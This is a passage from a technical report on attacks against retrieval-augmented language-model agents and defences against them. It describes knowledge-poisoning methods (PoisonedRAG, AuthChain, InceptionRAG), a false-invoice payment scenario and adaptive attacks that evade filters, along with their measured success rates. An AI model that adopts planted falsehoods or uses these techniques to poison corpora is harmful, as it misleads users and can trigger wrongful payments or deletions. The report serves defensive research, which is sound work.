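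Garby and colleagues address weaknesses in the tracking itself. In CaMeL, a plan can set a variable to one value and change it only if a secret condition is met. Otherwise, the variable keeps its old value without getting a secret label, but anyone who sees that value can infer that the condition was not met. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and used a proof-checking program to prove that its labels prevent such hidden flows, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes.

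Their agent also allows endorsement, an explicit step in the plan that accepts an untrusted value for a particular purpose. This let it complete about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

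### A false account number in an invoice

Neither source ranking nor a fixed plan can stop an agent from paying the wrong account when an attacker has altered the payment details. Suppose an employee asks the finance agent to pay this month's invoice from a stationery supplier, but an attacker with access to the folder of incoming invoices has changed only the account number. The invoice contains no hidden text or commands.

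The planning model correctly writes a program that reads the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. The quarantined model copies the number accurately.

| Defence | Effect on the false invoice |
|---|---|
| Filter for hidden instructions | Finds nothing |
| Source ranking | Has no command to disregard |
| Plan fixed in advance | Already includes the payment |
| Policy that refuses untrusted account numbers | Blocks it, along with every genuine invoice |
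| Endorsement of the account number | Pays the attacker |
| Account number taken from the supplier record | Pays the supplier |

Garby and colleagues think defences that track information flow cannot stop such attacks, because the labels record where a number came from but not whether it is correct. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise exclude payments directed by a document from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The problem is a special case of documents that state falsehoods, in which the falsehood leads to a payment instead of a wrong answer.

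*A2AS* (2025) describes a related attack in which a hidden instruction makes an assistant replace a supplier's account number. It proposes that a person confirm bank details, but acknowledges that employees cannot reliably check invoice details at scale. Confirmation would not help here if the employee compared the payment only with the invoice, because the two numbers would match.

The company can avoid the problem by taking the account number from a supplier record that the agent cannot change, and using the invoice only for the amount and reference. If the invoice lists a different account number, the agent should stop the payment. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so an employee would then need to call the supplier on a telephone number that the company had before the invoice arrived.

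## How poisoned documents change an agent's answers

A planted document can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, as the false invoice did. The document states something untrue, the agent retrieves it to answer an ordinary question, and the model repeats the claim. Data poisoning was the largest topic in the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues classified, at 28.4%.

### What PoisonedRAG assumes

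*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that later studies commonly use as a baseline. The attacker picks a question that users will ask and a false answer to it. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model, and needs only permission to add a few texts to the corpus. Outsiders have this permission if the corpus includes open web pages or Wikipedia, and employees often have it on a company wiki.

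Let *Q* be the question, *R* the false answer, *D* the corpus and *G* the set of planted texts. If *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ *G*) stands for the *k* passages that the system retrieves, the attack succeeds when

LLM(*Q*; *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ *G*)) = *R*

From this, Zou and colleagues derive the two conditions introduced earlier: the system must retrieve the passage, and the passage must lead the model to the false answer. The second condition requires the model to give the answer *R* when the planted passage is its only context. They expect such a passage to work alongside other passages too, but the condition doesn't test this.

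The two conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Each planted passage therefore has one part that resembles the question and another that states the falsehood in ordinary prose. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and relies on the wording of the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the embedding model and adjusts the text to bring its vector closer to the question's. The white-box version is realistic when a system uses a public embedding model, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

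### Five passages among millions

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public question sets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. Without an attack, the system answered 70–83% of the questions correctly. They then planted five passages for each question, the same number the system retrieved for each answer. The table shows the range of attack success rates across eight models.

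| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Black-box, GPT-4 | Black-box, all models | White-box, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 92% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Knowing the retriever helped the attacker little because the black-box passages already filled 89–100% of the places in the prompt. Writing each passage took only one to three language model queries on average.

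The scoring slightly overstated the attacks' success. It counted any output that contained the false answer, which would include one that mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read the Natural Questions answers themselves, the success rate of black-box attacks on GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

Out of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. An organisation that monitors only its system's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

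### Retrieval and adoption

The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

A model "adopts" a falsehood if it gives the false answer once the planted text is in its prompt. If the system retrieves the planted passage 90% of the time and the model then adopts the falsehood half the time, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Zou and colleagues' comparisons on Natural Questions show what happens when either retrieval or adoption is missing.

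| Planted text | Share of the five places taken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The falsehood only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The main experiment makes it unusually easy for the model to adopt the planted answer. With five planted passages and five retrieved (*k* = 5), the planted ones can fill every place, and on HotpotQA they did so for practically every question. The model then had no genuine passage to compare them with, so the high success rates mostly show that a model will repeat the only evidence it receives.

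Zou and colleagues also increased *k* to 50 on HotpotQA. The five planted passages already ranked in the top five, so the system still retrieved them, along with 45 genuine ones. The attack success rate fell to 41%, entirely because the model adopted the planted answer less often. That rate is still high for passages outnumbered nine to one, although many of the 45 may not have addressed the question.

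Grading the passages for relevance did not solve the problem either. Self-RAG and CRAG, two more elaborate RAG designs that do this, gave the false answer to 70–87% of the questions. The planted passages were relevant, so they could pass a relevance check.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) repeated the attack at two poisoning levels and used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the falsehood. On HotpotQA, 35 of 100 answers endorsed it at the lower level and 77 at the higher level. The numbers for Natural Questions were 42 and 59. In most successful cases, a single planted passage was enough to reproduce the false answer. Additional planted passages may help the attack mainly by displacing genuine ones.

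### One document, or two that look harmless

Later attacks use fewer documents. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that plants a single document per question in a corpus that the public can read and modify. It targets questions that require linking several facts, so the document has to cover more than a simple false statement would. The document also has to outweigh what the model learned in training. Chang and colleagues report that AuthChain succeeded significantly more often than earlier attacks on six models and was harder for defences to detect. Limiting how many documents each user can add would therefore not prevent this kind of attack.

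An attack can fail even when the planted document ranks high in the search results. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which also studies attacks with one document, compared four retrievers and found that ranking the planted document first more often did not always lead to more false answers.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the falsehood between two documents. In the travel-claim example from the start of the report, one planted page could say that contractors have 90 days to file a claim, and another that staff and contractors have the same deadline. A model that reads both may conclude that staff have 90 days, although neither page says so. A filter that examines one document at a time would not find the falsehood.

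Of the ten passages the system retrieved for each question, eight were genuine and two were planted. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and no filter, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 90.3% of those from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 and Grok 4 Fast gave the false answer 80–87.6% of the time.

An attack like this normally needs the system to retrieve both documents. If each has a 90% chance of retrieval and the retrievals are independent, the system retrieves both only 81% of the time. *Prevented is Not Protected* includes a test in which the system had to retrieve one genuine and one planted passage together, which it did in 149 of 311 cases (48%). For InceptionRAG to reach 88%, the system must have retrieved both planted documents at least about that often.

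Zhang and colleagues assume more access than Zou and colleagues do. Their attacker can query the finished system, up to 25 times for a difficult question, and use its responses to choose the wording of the poisoned documents. The documents also contain short claims of authority or instructions to connect the two statements. InceptionRAG is therefore partly an instruction attack, so the headline success rates don't show how well the two false statements would work alone.

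The attack also did well against five existing filters. AVFilter looks for passages that attract an unusual share of the model's attention. InceptionRAG still succeeded against it on 72.3% of Natural Questions, while older attacks reached 16.7% at most. Against RAGForensics, which has a language model judge the passages, InceptionRAG's success rate stayed above 48% on all three question sets. Its success rate dropped more on HotpotQA against FilterRAG, a filter based on keyword frequency. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that keeps documents apart so that the model cannot combine them. They also found that larger models were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at drawing the conclusion the attacker intends.

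### When the attacker does not know the question

Attackers design these attacks around questions they know in advance, but users may word those questions differently. Zou and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rephrase each question after they had planted the passages. With PaLM 2, the black-box attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

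*Confundo* (2026) presents an attack designed for practical systems and finds that earlier attacks were more fragile. Even slight rephrasing could halve their effectiveness, and they worked only when the system did not preprocess the documents, for example because the documents were short. Splitting a longer document into chunks can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that contains the falsehood.

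Results also vary because an agent writes its own search queries. Zou and colleagues tested their black-box passages on an agent that could search the corpus several times before answering. It gave the false answer to 72% of Natural Questions, 58% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of MS-MARCO questions. The rates were probably lower partly because the agent's queries resembled the planted text less closely than the original questions did.

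It is more reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the question in advance inside an organisation than on the open web. Many employees ask how long they have to file a travel claim, and an agent that runs the same task every night may send the same query each time. Whether the attacker can write to the corpus varies much more. The success rates are measured with the planted text already in the corpus, so if admission to the corpus is controlled, they have to be multiplied by the chance that the text gets in.

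### Does a larger corpus help?

The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports that when J. Lin, a student at Jinan University, reproduced PoisonedRAG, the attack succeeded less often as the corpus grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The thesis gives no rates for the decline.

Zou and colleagues got a different result with far larger corpora. Their black-box attack succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions with 2.7 million texts and on 95% with 21 million Wikipedia passages. The two findings may be compatible. A planted passage written to match a question will outrank almost any unrelated document, so adding millions of unrelated documents changes little. But a corpus of a few dozen documents may contain nothing else that addresses the question, and the first documents added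 may be the first to compete with the planted passage.

Tests of corpus size should separate these two effects. *ToxicRAG* uses corpora of 1,000 to 100,000 documents. Each includes all the documents relevant to the questions, and the rest are randomly chosen background texts. The number of good documents on the same subject is probably a better guide for defenders than the total number of documents.

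### A graph of building regulations

A thesis by He, dated November 2026, tested poisoning on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The system uses LightRAG, which has a language model extract a graph of entities and their relations from the documents. LightRAG then adds descriptions from this graph to the prompt alongside retrieved passages. The corpus had only 850 chunks, and most of the 150 questions were about specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

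The main attack followed PoisonedRAG's black-box version. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the required correct values, and was not a refusal. No answer from the clean corpus met these criteria. The table's ranges cover the two halves of the question set, which the thesis tested separately.

| Planted passages per question | Attack succeeded | Correct value missing |
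|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11–16% | 34–40% |
| 3 | 15–17% | 46–49% |
| 5 | 22–27% | 60–62% |

With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded in at least two of three repeats for 33 of the 150 questions (22%). Retrieval does not explain why this rate is much lower than in PoisonedRAG, since every answer cited the planted passage even when there was only one per question. But the prompt had room for 20 chunks, so the planted passages did not push out the correct ones. With five planted passages, the average answer cited about five planted sources and seven genuine ones.

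The stricter scoring also lowered the rate, because an answer that gave both values would count as a success in PoisonedRAG but not in the thesis. Zou and colleagues also used models from 2023, while the thesis used a DeepSeek V4 model. The experiments therefore don't show how much each difference contributed to the lower rate.

A second attack targeted the graph by planting false relations about entities that appear in several parts of the regulations. It succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions, fewer than the attack on the text, although the thesis had predicted it would succeed more often. Seven of the failures were questions for which no suitable text could be written to plant. False claims still reached the prompt through the graph's descriptions.

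Checking only for a single preset wrong answer can miss serious damage. In three further cases in the thesis, a planted notice claimed that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that the amendment had replaced the original rule. None counted as a successful attack, because the answers still included the old value. The scoring rated ten of them as fully correct, yet an architect who followed them would use the wrong number.

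The wording of an answer was a weak sign of whether it was false. In one comparison, poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers in emphatic language fell by only 4.3 points. When the model rated its own confidence, answers with the top rating were correct 91.4% of the time on the clean corpus and 61.6% on the poisoned one. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low would therefore give many of the false answers without asking.

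The thesis covers one system, one model and questions written by its author, so 22% is not a general rate for graph-based systems. It does show that poisoned documents can be retrieved almost every time but cause false answers much less often when genuine evidence stays in the prompt.

### When the agent acts on the answer

An agent can put a false answer straight into a tool call, whereas a person might notice that it looks wrong or check it first. Suppose an employee asks a maintenance agent to delete old backups every night, and the agent looks up the retention period on the staff wiki. The genuine page lists 90 days, but a planted page lists seven. If the model adopts the planted value, the agent deletes almost three months of backups that should have been kept. The agent has permission to delete old backups, and the planted page contains no command.

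The chance of harm has a third factor:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved) × P(carried out | adopted)

If an agent works without review, the last factor is close to 1. Repetition increases the risk further, because correct answers on other nights do not restore deleted backups. If the model uses the false period on one night in 20, and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion in 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

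In PoisonedRAG's agent experiment, the agent could only search and give a final answer, so the experiment doesn't measure this kind of harm. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) comes closer, since its corpus consists of policy rules. After the researchers planted one rule, about 85% of the test prompts retrieved it. The planted rule made up 1.6% of the corpus, which implies about 60 genuine rules. In a collection this small, one planted text can reach most requests, whereas PoisonedRAG's passages hardly affected questions they didn't target. The 85% measures retrieval, however, so the share of wrong decisions could be much lower.

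The banking tests by Garby and colleagues did measure actions, but in the two attacks that succeeded, the user had told the agent which file to use. These cases therefore don't show whether a planted document would appear in the search results.

A test of poisoning in an agent should record the values in its tool calls as well as its answers, because an agent that has to enter a single number must choose between the old value and the one in a fabricated amendment. A person who sees both values can look up the amendment. In the backup example, the organisation could limit the damage by setting a minimum retention period in the backup system, where neither the wiki nor the agent can change it.

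## Protecting the corpus and screening what is retrieved

A planted document can change an answer only if it enters the corpus, ranks high enough to be retrieved, gets past any filter and then influences the model's output. Defenders can act at each stage. Controls on what enters the corpus work however the attacker words the document. Most later defences look for some trait of planted text. An attacker who knows the trait can try to avoid it, and these defences also discard some legitimate text.

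### Who can write to the corpus

Many RAG systems automatically copy documents from wikis, shared folders, mailboxes and ticket queues. Anyone who can write to one of these sources can add text to the corpus, including outsiders who email an indexed mailbox and agents that save notes to a wiki. The operator should approve each source separately and know who can write to it. Only the indexing program should be able to insert text into the index, because any other account that could do so would bypass every check on documents.

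Reviewing pages before they are indexed can catch false statements. Few organisations could review every edit, so reviews should focus on pages that state deadlines, amounts, account details or access rules. The department responsible for the rule should approve each page. In the travel-claim example, Finance would see that a new wiki page gives staff 90 days instead of 30. Reviewers need to see the text that the indexing program extracts, because a page can contain words that a browser hides but the model receives. A language model can help by flagging contradictions with approved pages, but it should not be able to approve anything because it reads the hostile text too.

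The indexing program should also record each document's provenance: the source system, the account that wrote it, the time and the person who approved it. Every chunk has to keep this record because the system retrieves chunks, not whole documents. The details must come from the source system's own records, since anyone can write a false origin into a document. In He's thesis on building regulations, answers repeated a false value from a planted notice about a supposed amendment. Provenance would have shown that the notice did not come from the body that issues the regulations. But provenance cannot show that a statement is true, and the record for a page written with a stolen Finance account would look legitimate.

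Keeping earlier versions lets the operator undo a bad change. Restoring the wiki page may still leave the planted text in the index, cached answers, summaries and an agent's memory, so the operator has to check those too. If the system logs the chunk versions used for each answer, the operator can find the answers and tool calls that relied on the planted text. Someone then has to check each one, because rolling back the corpus does not reverse actions the agent has already taken.

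Separate indexes for trusted and open sources limit how much of the prompt an attacker can fill. If a system retrieves five passages from a single index, five planted passages can take every place, as they did for most questions in PoisonedRAG. If the system reserves three of those places for the approved handbook, planted wiki pages can take at most two. For questions about deadlines or payments, the system could search only the handbook and tell the employee if it finds nothing.

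### The reader's own access rights

An index usually contains text from documents that different people are allowed to read, and the search program can read all of it. If the program doesn't check who is asking, it becomes a confused deputy, and an employee who may not open the redundancy plan can find out which offices will close. Telling the model to keep the plan secret is unreliable, because the model may paraphrase it or follow a later instruction to reveal it. The search program therefore has to check the employee's rights before it passes any text to the model.

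The permission check works best as part of the search. If the system first picks the five best passages and then drops any the employee isn't allowed to read, it may have only one left, even though the index contains other useful passages. Many indexes also store a copy of each document's reader list, which can be out of date, so someone who left the personnel department on Monday may keep access until the next update. For sensitive documents, the system can check current permissions at the source during each search. Cached answers need the same check, or one employee may receive an answer that the system wrote for another.

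These checks also reduce the number of people a planted document can affect, because a file in one employee's private folder should never appear in a colleague's results. They do not block text that the victim is allowed to read, such as the hostile email in the EchoLeak case.

### Making a planted passage lose its rank

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) presents two defences that try to keep planted documents out of the search results. They change how the retriever scores documents and leave the language model unchanged. Both assume that an attacker has added words to an otherwise irrelevant document to make it match a question.

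RAGPart splits each document into fragments, for example five, and computes a vector for each. It then averages the vectors in every group of three, which gives ten averaged vectors per document. The system searches with each of the ten and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. The attacker's words may dominate one fragment, but averaging dilutes their effect.

The developers' calculation assumes that a group misleads the search only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten groups contain both, and the other seven win the vote. If three fragments are poisoned, seven of the ten groups contain at least two, and the protection fails. RAGPart therefore works better against a small insertion in a long document than against a short passage that the attacker wrote in full.

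RAGMask works on documents the search has already found. It hides a few tokens at a time and measures each document's similarity to the question again. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the documents again without the deleted tokens.

The researchers tested both defences with four retrievers on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a set of financial questions. They counted an attack as successful if the system retrieved at least one planted document, so the rates do not show how often a model would have given a false answer. The table gives the ranges across the four retrievers for Natural Questions.

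| Attack | Undefended | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied into the document | 63–78% | 0–3% | 4–9% |
| Optimised tokens in one place | 10–87% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| Optimised tokens spread out | 15–85% | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| Document reworded by a trained model | 70–91% | 3–7% | 4–8% |

The last attack, AdvRAGgen, produces ordinary prose. A common older filter removes text with high perplexity (text to which a language model assigns a low probability). Genuine documents had an average perplexity of 143 and AdvRAGgen's had an average of 74, so by the filter's measure the planted documents were more natural than the genuine ones.

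The defences considerably reduced the share of honest queries for which the system found at least one relevant document, although the paper's summary says they preserve usefulness.

| Retriever | Undefended | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

RAGMask hid one token at a time in this test but ten at a time in the attack tests, so its figures in the two tables come from different settings. A smaller experiment on FiQA used the same settings for both measurements. With a strict threshold, RAGMask cut AdvRAGgen's success rate from 95% to 7%, while the share of honest queries with a relevant result fell from 74% to 66%. With a looser threshold, that share fell by only one percentage point, but 28% of the attacks got through.

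Neither defence can stop a plainly worded falsehood about the subject of the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It matches a question about France's capital as well as a true document does. In Zou and colleagues' tests, passages containing only the falsehood still took about half the places in the prompt, so removing the copied question would have kept out only some of PoisonedRAG's passages.

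### Filtering the retrieved passages

Three newer defences check the retrieved passages before the model answers. Each assumes something different about what a planted passage looks like, and each can mistake a particular kind of legitimate passage for an attack.

FilterRAG treats a high concentration of words from the question and its answer as suspicious. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues introduced it in August 2025 in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A small language model first answers the question from one passage alone. The filter then calculates

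density = *n* / *u*

Here *n* is how often the passage uses words close in meaning to those in the question or the small model's answer, and *u* is the number of different words in the passage. FilterRAG discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more. A passage with *n* = 15 and *u* = 50 has a density of 0.3 and is discarded, while one with *n* = 8 and *u* = 80 has a density of 0.1 and is kept.

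The researchers tested the filter on 100 questions from each of the three PoisonedRAG question sets. These are the results for the black-box attack with GPT-4.

| Question set | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, FilterRAG | Accuracy, clean corpus | Accuracy, FilterRAG under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90% | 9% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 9% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Natural Questions | 87% | 3% | 83.3% | 81.8% |

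The 9% on HotpotQA is no higher than the rate at which the system gave the attacker's answer with a clean corpus. When the attacker knew the retriever, accuracy with FilterRAG fell to about 73% on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Edemacu and colleagues report that the filter removed some honest passages, but not how many. The threshold also needs careful tuning. On MS-MARCO, lowering it to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 62.4% because the filter removed more honest passages. With the threshold raised to 0.3, planted passages made up 23% of what the model received.

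The tests used only PoisonedRAG attacks, and each search was set up to return two planted and two genuine passages. In a company corpus, the filter might well discard an FAQ page, because such pages repeat the question and give a short answer, as PoisonedRAG's passages do. An attacker could also lower the density by adding unrelated sentences.

RAGuard, from July 2026, looks for a passage whose removal changes the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all the passages and then once more with each passage left out. Every passage gets a score

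*A* = (1 − *s*) + 0.5 · max(0, Δ*H*)

where *s* is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that passage, and Δ*H* is how much more uncertain the model is with the passage than without it. RAGuard removes the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the model has to answer six times before the final answer.

RAGuard also includes a retriever trained to rank planted passages lower. On Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, the trained retriever reduced the attack success rate only from 10.1% to 7.2%. With the removal step added, no attacks succeeded at either 10% or 30% poisoning. Kumar and colleagues do not count the legitimate passages the removal step discarded, but they report how often the correct document was among the five results. With the trained retriever, the removal step lowered this share from 31.9% to 31.4% at 10% poisoning, and from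 31.8% to 27.4% at 30%. Most searches missed the correct document even before the removal step, so the test is weak evidence about systems with good retrieval.

RAGuard's main experiments placed at most one planted passage among the results. If two planted passages state the same falsehood, leaving out either one does not change the answer, so RAGuard detects nothing unusual. Kumar and colleagues describe this weakness and have not yet tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG, which plants five passages per question. RAGuard can also remove the only genuine passage that answers the question. If only the finance handbook gives the 30-day deadline, for example, leaving it out changes the answer more than leaving out any other page.

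*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the opposite idea and treats close agreement between passages as suspicious. In 896 of the 900 searches it examined with planted passages, those passages were closer in meaning to one another than to the genuine ones. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and clusters the rest by the distance between their vectors. It then removes the cluster of at least three passages that scores highest on size, compactness and relevance to the question.

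Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on the same three question sets with six language models. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack had an average success rate of 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. The white-box version reached 16.2% on MS-MARCO. They also counted the legitimate passages that GuardRAG removed.

| Situation | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|
| Black-box attack, HotpotQA | 3% |
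| Black-box attack, Natural Questions | 6% |
| Black-box attack, MS-MARCO | 10% |
| No attack | 11.4% |
| No attack, near-copies of correct passages added | 27.2% |
| No attack, paraphrases of correct passages added | 35.6% |

GuardRAG may remove a legitimate cluster when there is no planted one to remove. The near-copies did little harm because one version of each remained, but the paraphrases reduced accuracy from 90% to 72%. In one example, for a question about which county a Pennsylvania town is in, GuardRAG clustered five planted passages with four correct ones and deleted all nine, which left an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training data, which would not include a company's travel rules.

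GuardRAG cannot detect fewer than three planted passages, while RAGuard has trouble with more than one. Running both would cover most cases, but two planted passages that agree could get past both filters, and together the filters would discard more legitimate passages than either would alone.

### Answering from each passage separately

Aggregation limits the influence of each retrieved passage without having to identify suspicious ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced this approach with a system called RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately and combines the answers. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group. If there are ten passages, each in its own group, one planted passage can change only one of the ten answers, whatever it contains.

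Combining free text is harder than counting votes, because "30 days" and "one month" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG compares keywords or the probabilities of the next word, which loses much of the content of longer answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, combine the passages in a different way:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. The software drops passages from which it cannot answer.
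2. A second model compares every pair of answers and decides whether they contradict each other.
3. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model answers the question again from that set.

With 20 passages, the third step checks about a million sets, which takes milliseconds. The repeated calls to the model take much longer.

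Shen and colleagues placed a hostile instruction in one of ten passages. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | No attack | Attack in the first passage | Attack in the last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger when the task was to write a biography. There, also without an attack, a language model used as a judge gave the undefended system 81 out of 100, ReliabilityRAG 80 and RobustRAG 61.

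For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two passages from 50 results, choosing high-ranked passages more often, and compares the answers generated from each sample. With the weights used in the tests, a planted passage in first place would be in about four of the 20 samples on average. A passage in 50th place would appear in at least one sample in only about 2% of searches. This helps if the attacker struggles to get passages to the top of the results. PoisonedRAG's passages usually reached the top, but web search engines also rank pages by site reputation, which is harder to fake than a close match to the question.

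Answering from single passages works poorly for questions that need several facts. If one page says who manages the Leeds office and another gives that person's telephone number, the model can't find the Leeds manager's number from either page alone. Pathmanathan and colleagues raise the same objection to this kind of defence, and also note the computation needed to run the model on every passage. However, isolating passages should hinder InceptionRAG, which needs the model to combine two harmless-looking documents. ReliabilityRAG puts the chosen passages back into one prompt at the end, so it would still depend on having dropped those documents earlier.

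### How many planted passages a vote survives

A simple vote shows what aggregation can guarantee. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages and gets at most one answer from each. Seven passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer and two support none. An attacker replaces *r* of the ten passages with planted ones.

In the worst case, the attacker promotes the wrong answer that already has a vote, and every planted passage replaces one that supported the right answer. The right answer then has 7 − *r* votes and the wrong one 1 + *r*. The right answer wins if

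7 − *r* > 1 + *r*, and therefore if *r* < 3

| Passages replaced | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Wrong |

The vote is certain to survive two replacements. It might survive more if the planted passages replaced the ones that gave no answer, but a defender can't rely on that. In general, if the leading answer has *a* votes and the next one has *b*, the result is safe against *r* replacements as long as *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2. If all ten honest passages had agreed, the vote would have survived four replacements.

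Voting cannot protect the answer when most of the retrieved passages are planted and support the same falsehood. If six of ten passages are planted this way, the false answer gets at least six votes and the right answer gets at most four. From the votes alone, this looks the same as six honest passages and four planted ones, so a better way of counting cannot help.

The guarantee for ReliabilityRAG is similar but depends on how accurate the model that detects contradictions is. If that model never made a mistake and the honest passages all agreed, ReliabilityRAG would select exactly the honest ones whenever fewer than half of all passages were planted. Shen and colleagues also prove that, when the model does make mistakes, the chance of selecting a planted passage becomes very small as the number of passages grows, as long as at most a fifth are planted and the error rates stay below certain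 limits.

Those limits are strict. With ten passages, two of them planted, the proof applies only if the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers in fewer than about 6% of comparisons, and this limit falls as the number of honest passages grows. The model used in the experiments makes errors on about 9% of a standard test of such comparisons and about 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Comparing short answers to the same question may be easier, but the proof does not automatically cover a system with ten passages. For small numbers of passages, experiments provide better evidence than the proof.

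Jiao and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG against an attacker close to a majority. With three planted passages among ten, it reduced the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 32% to 16% with GPT-4o. With five, it raised the rate from 30% to 46% on HotpotQA and from 23% to 40% on MS-MARCO. Many of the honest passages probably dropped out because they did not answer the question, leaving the planted ones in the majority. ReliabilityRAG then removed the honest passages that contradicted them. These tests come from the developers of a competing defence, but the result is what we would expect once planted passages outnumber the honest ones that remain.

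### Which attacker each defence assumes

The reported success rates are hard to compare because each defence assumes a different attacker.

| Defence | Attacker it assumes | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGPart and RAGMask | Adds words to make an irrelevant document rank higher | A plain falsehood about the subject |
| FilterRAG | Fills passages with words from the question and answer | Longer passages with other content |
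| RAGuard | Gets one influential passage into the results | Two or more passages that agree |
| GuardRAG | Plants at least three similar passages | One or two passages, or varied ones |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | Controls a minority of the passages | A majority of the passages that answer |

Among the filters, only GuardRAG has been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In the milder attack, Jiao and colleagues divided five planted passages into two groups with different content. It succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 76% without the defence. In the stronger attack, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that did not form a tight cluster. The success rate rose to 23%, and only 64% of answers were correct.

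The other filters might do no better against such an attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart's averaging would require vectors of unusual length, which a defender could detect, but they did not test this. AdvRAGgen was trained against the retriever, not the defences, and the attacks on FilterRAG and RAGuard were not designed to evade those filters either. ReliabilityRAG's proof covers any wording the attacker chooses as long as its assumptions hold, so an adaptive attacker would try to break them, for example by planting more passages or by confusing the model that compares the answers.

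The filters also take time to run. Jiao and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per question for GuardRAG, 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG and 12.0 for RobustRAG. GuardRAG used about 400 tokens per question and ReliabilityRAG almost 2,000.

### A company handbook and an open web index

For a closed company handbook, most of the effort should go into controlling what gets into it. A few named people can write the pages, the responsible department can approve changes, and the operator can restore an earlier version within minutes. The search program should enforce each employee's access rights, and wiki pages should stay in a separate index that the agent does not use for deadlines, amounts or permissions.

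Filters and votes add little here because a handbook usually states each rule once. If one passage supports the right answer and nine support none, replacing even one passage could change the result of the vote. RAGuard might remove the one correct passage because the answer depends on it. If the handbook repeats a rule in several chapters, GuardRAG might remove all the passages that state it because they agree too closely.

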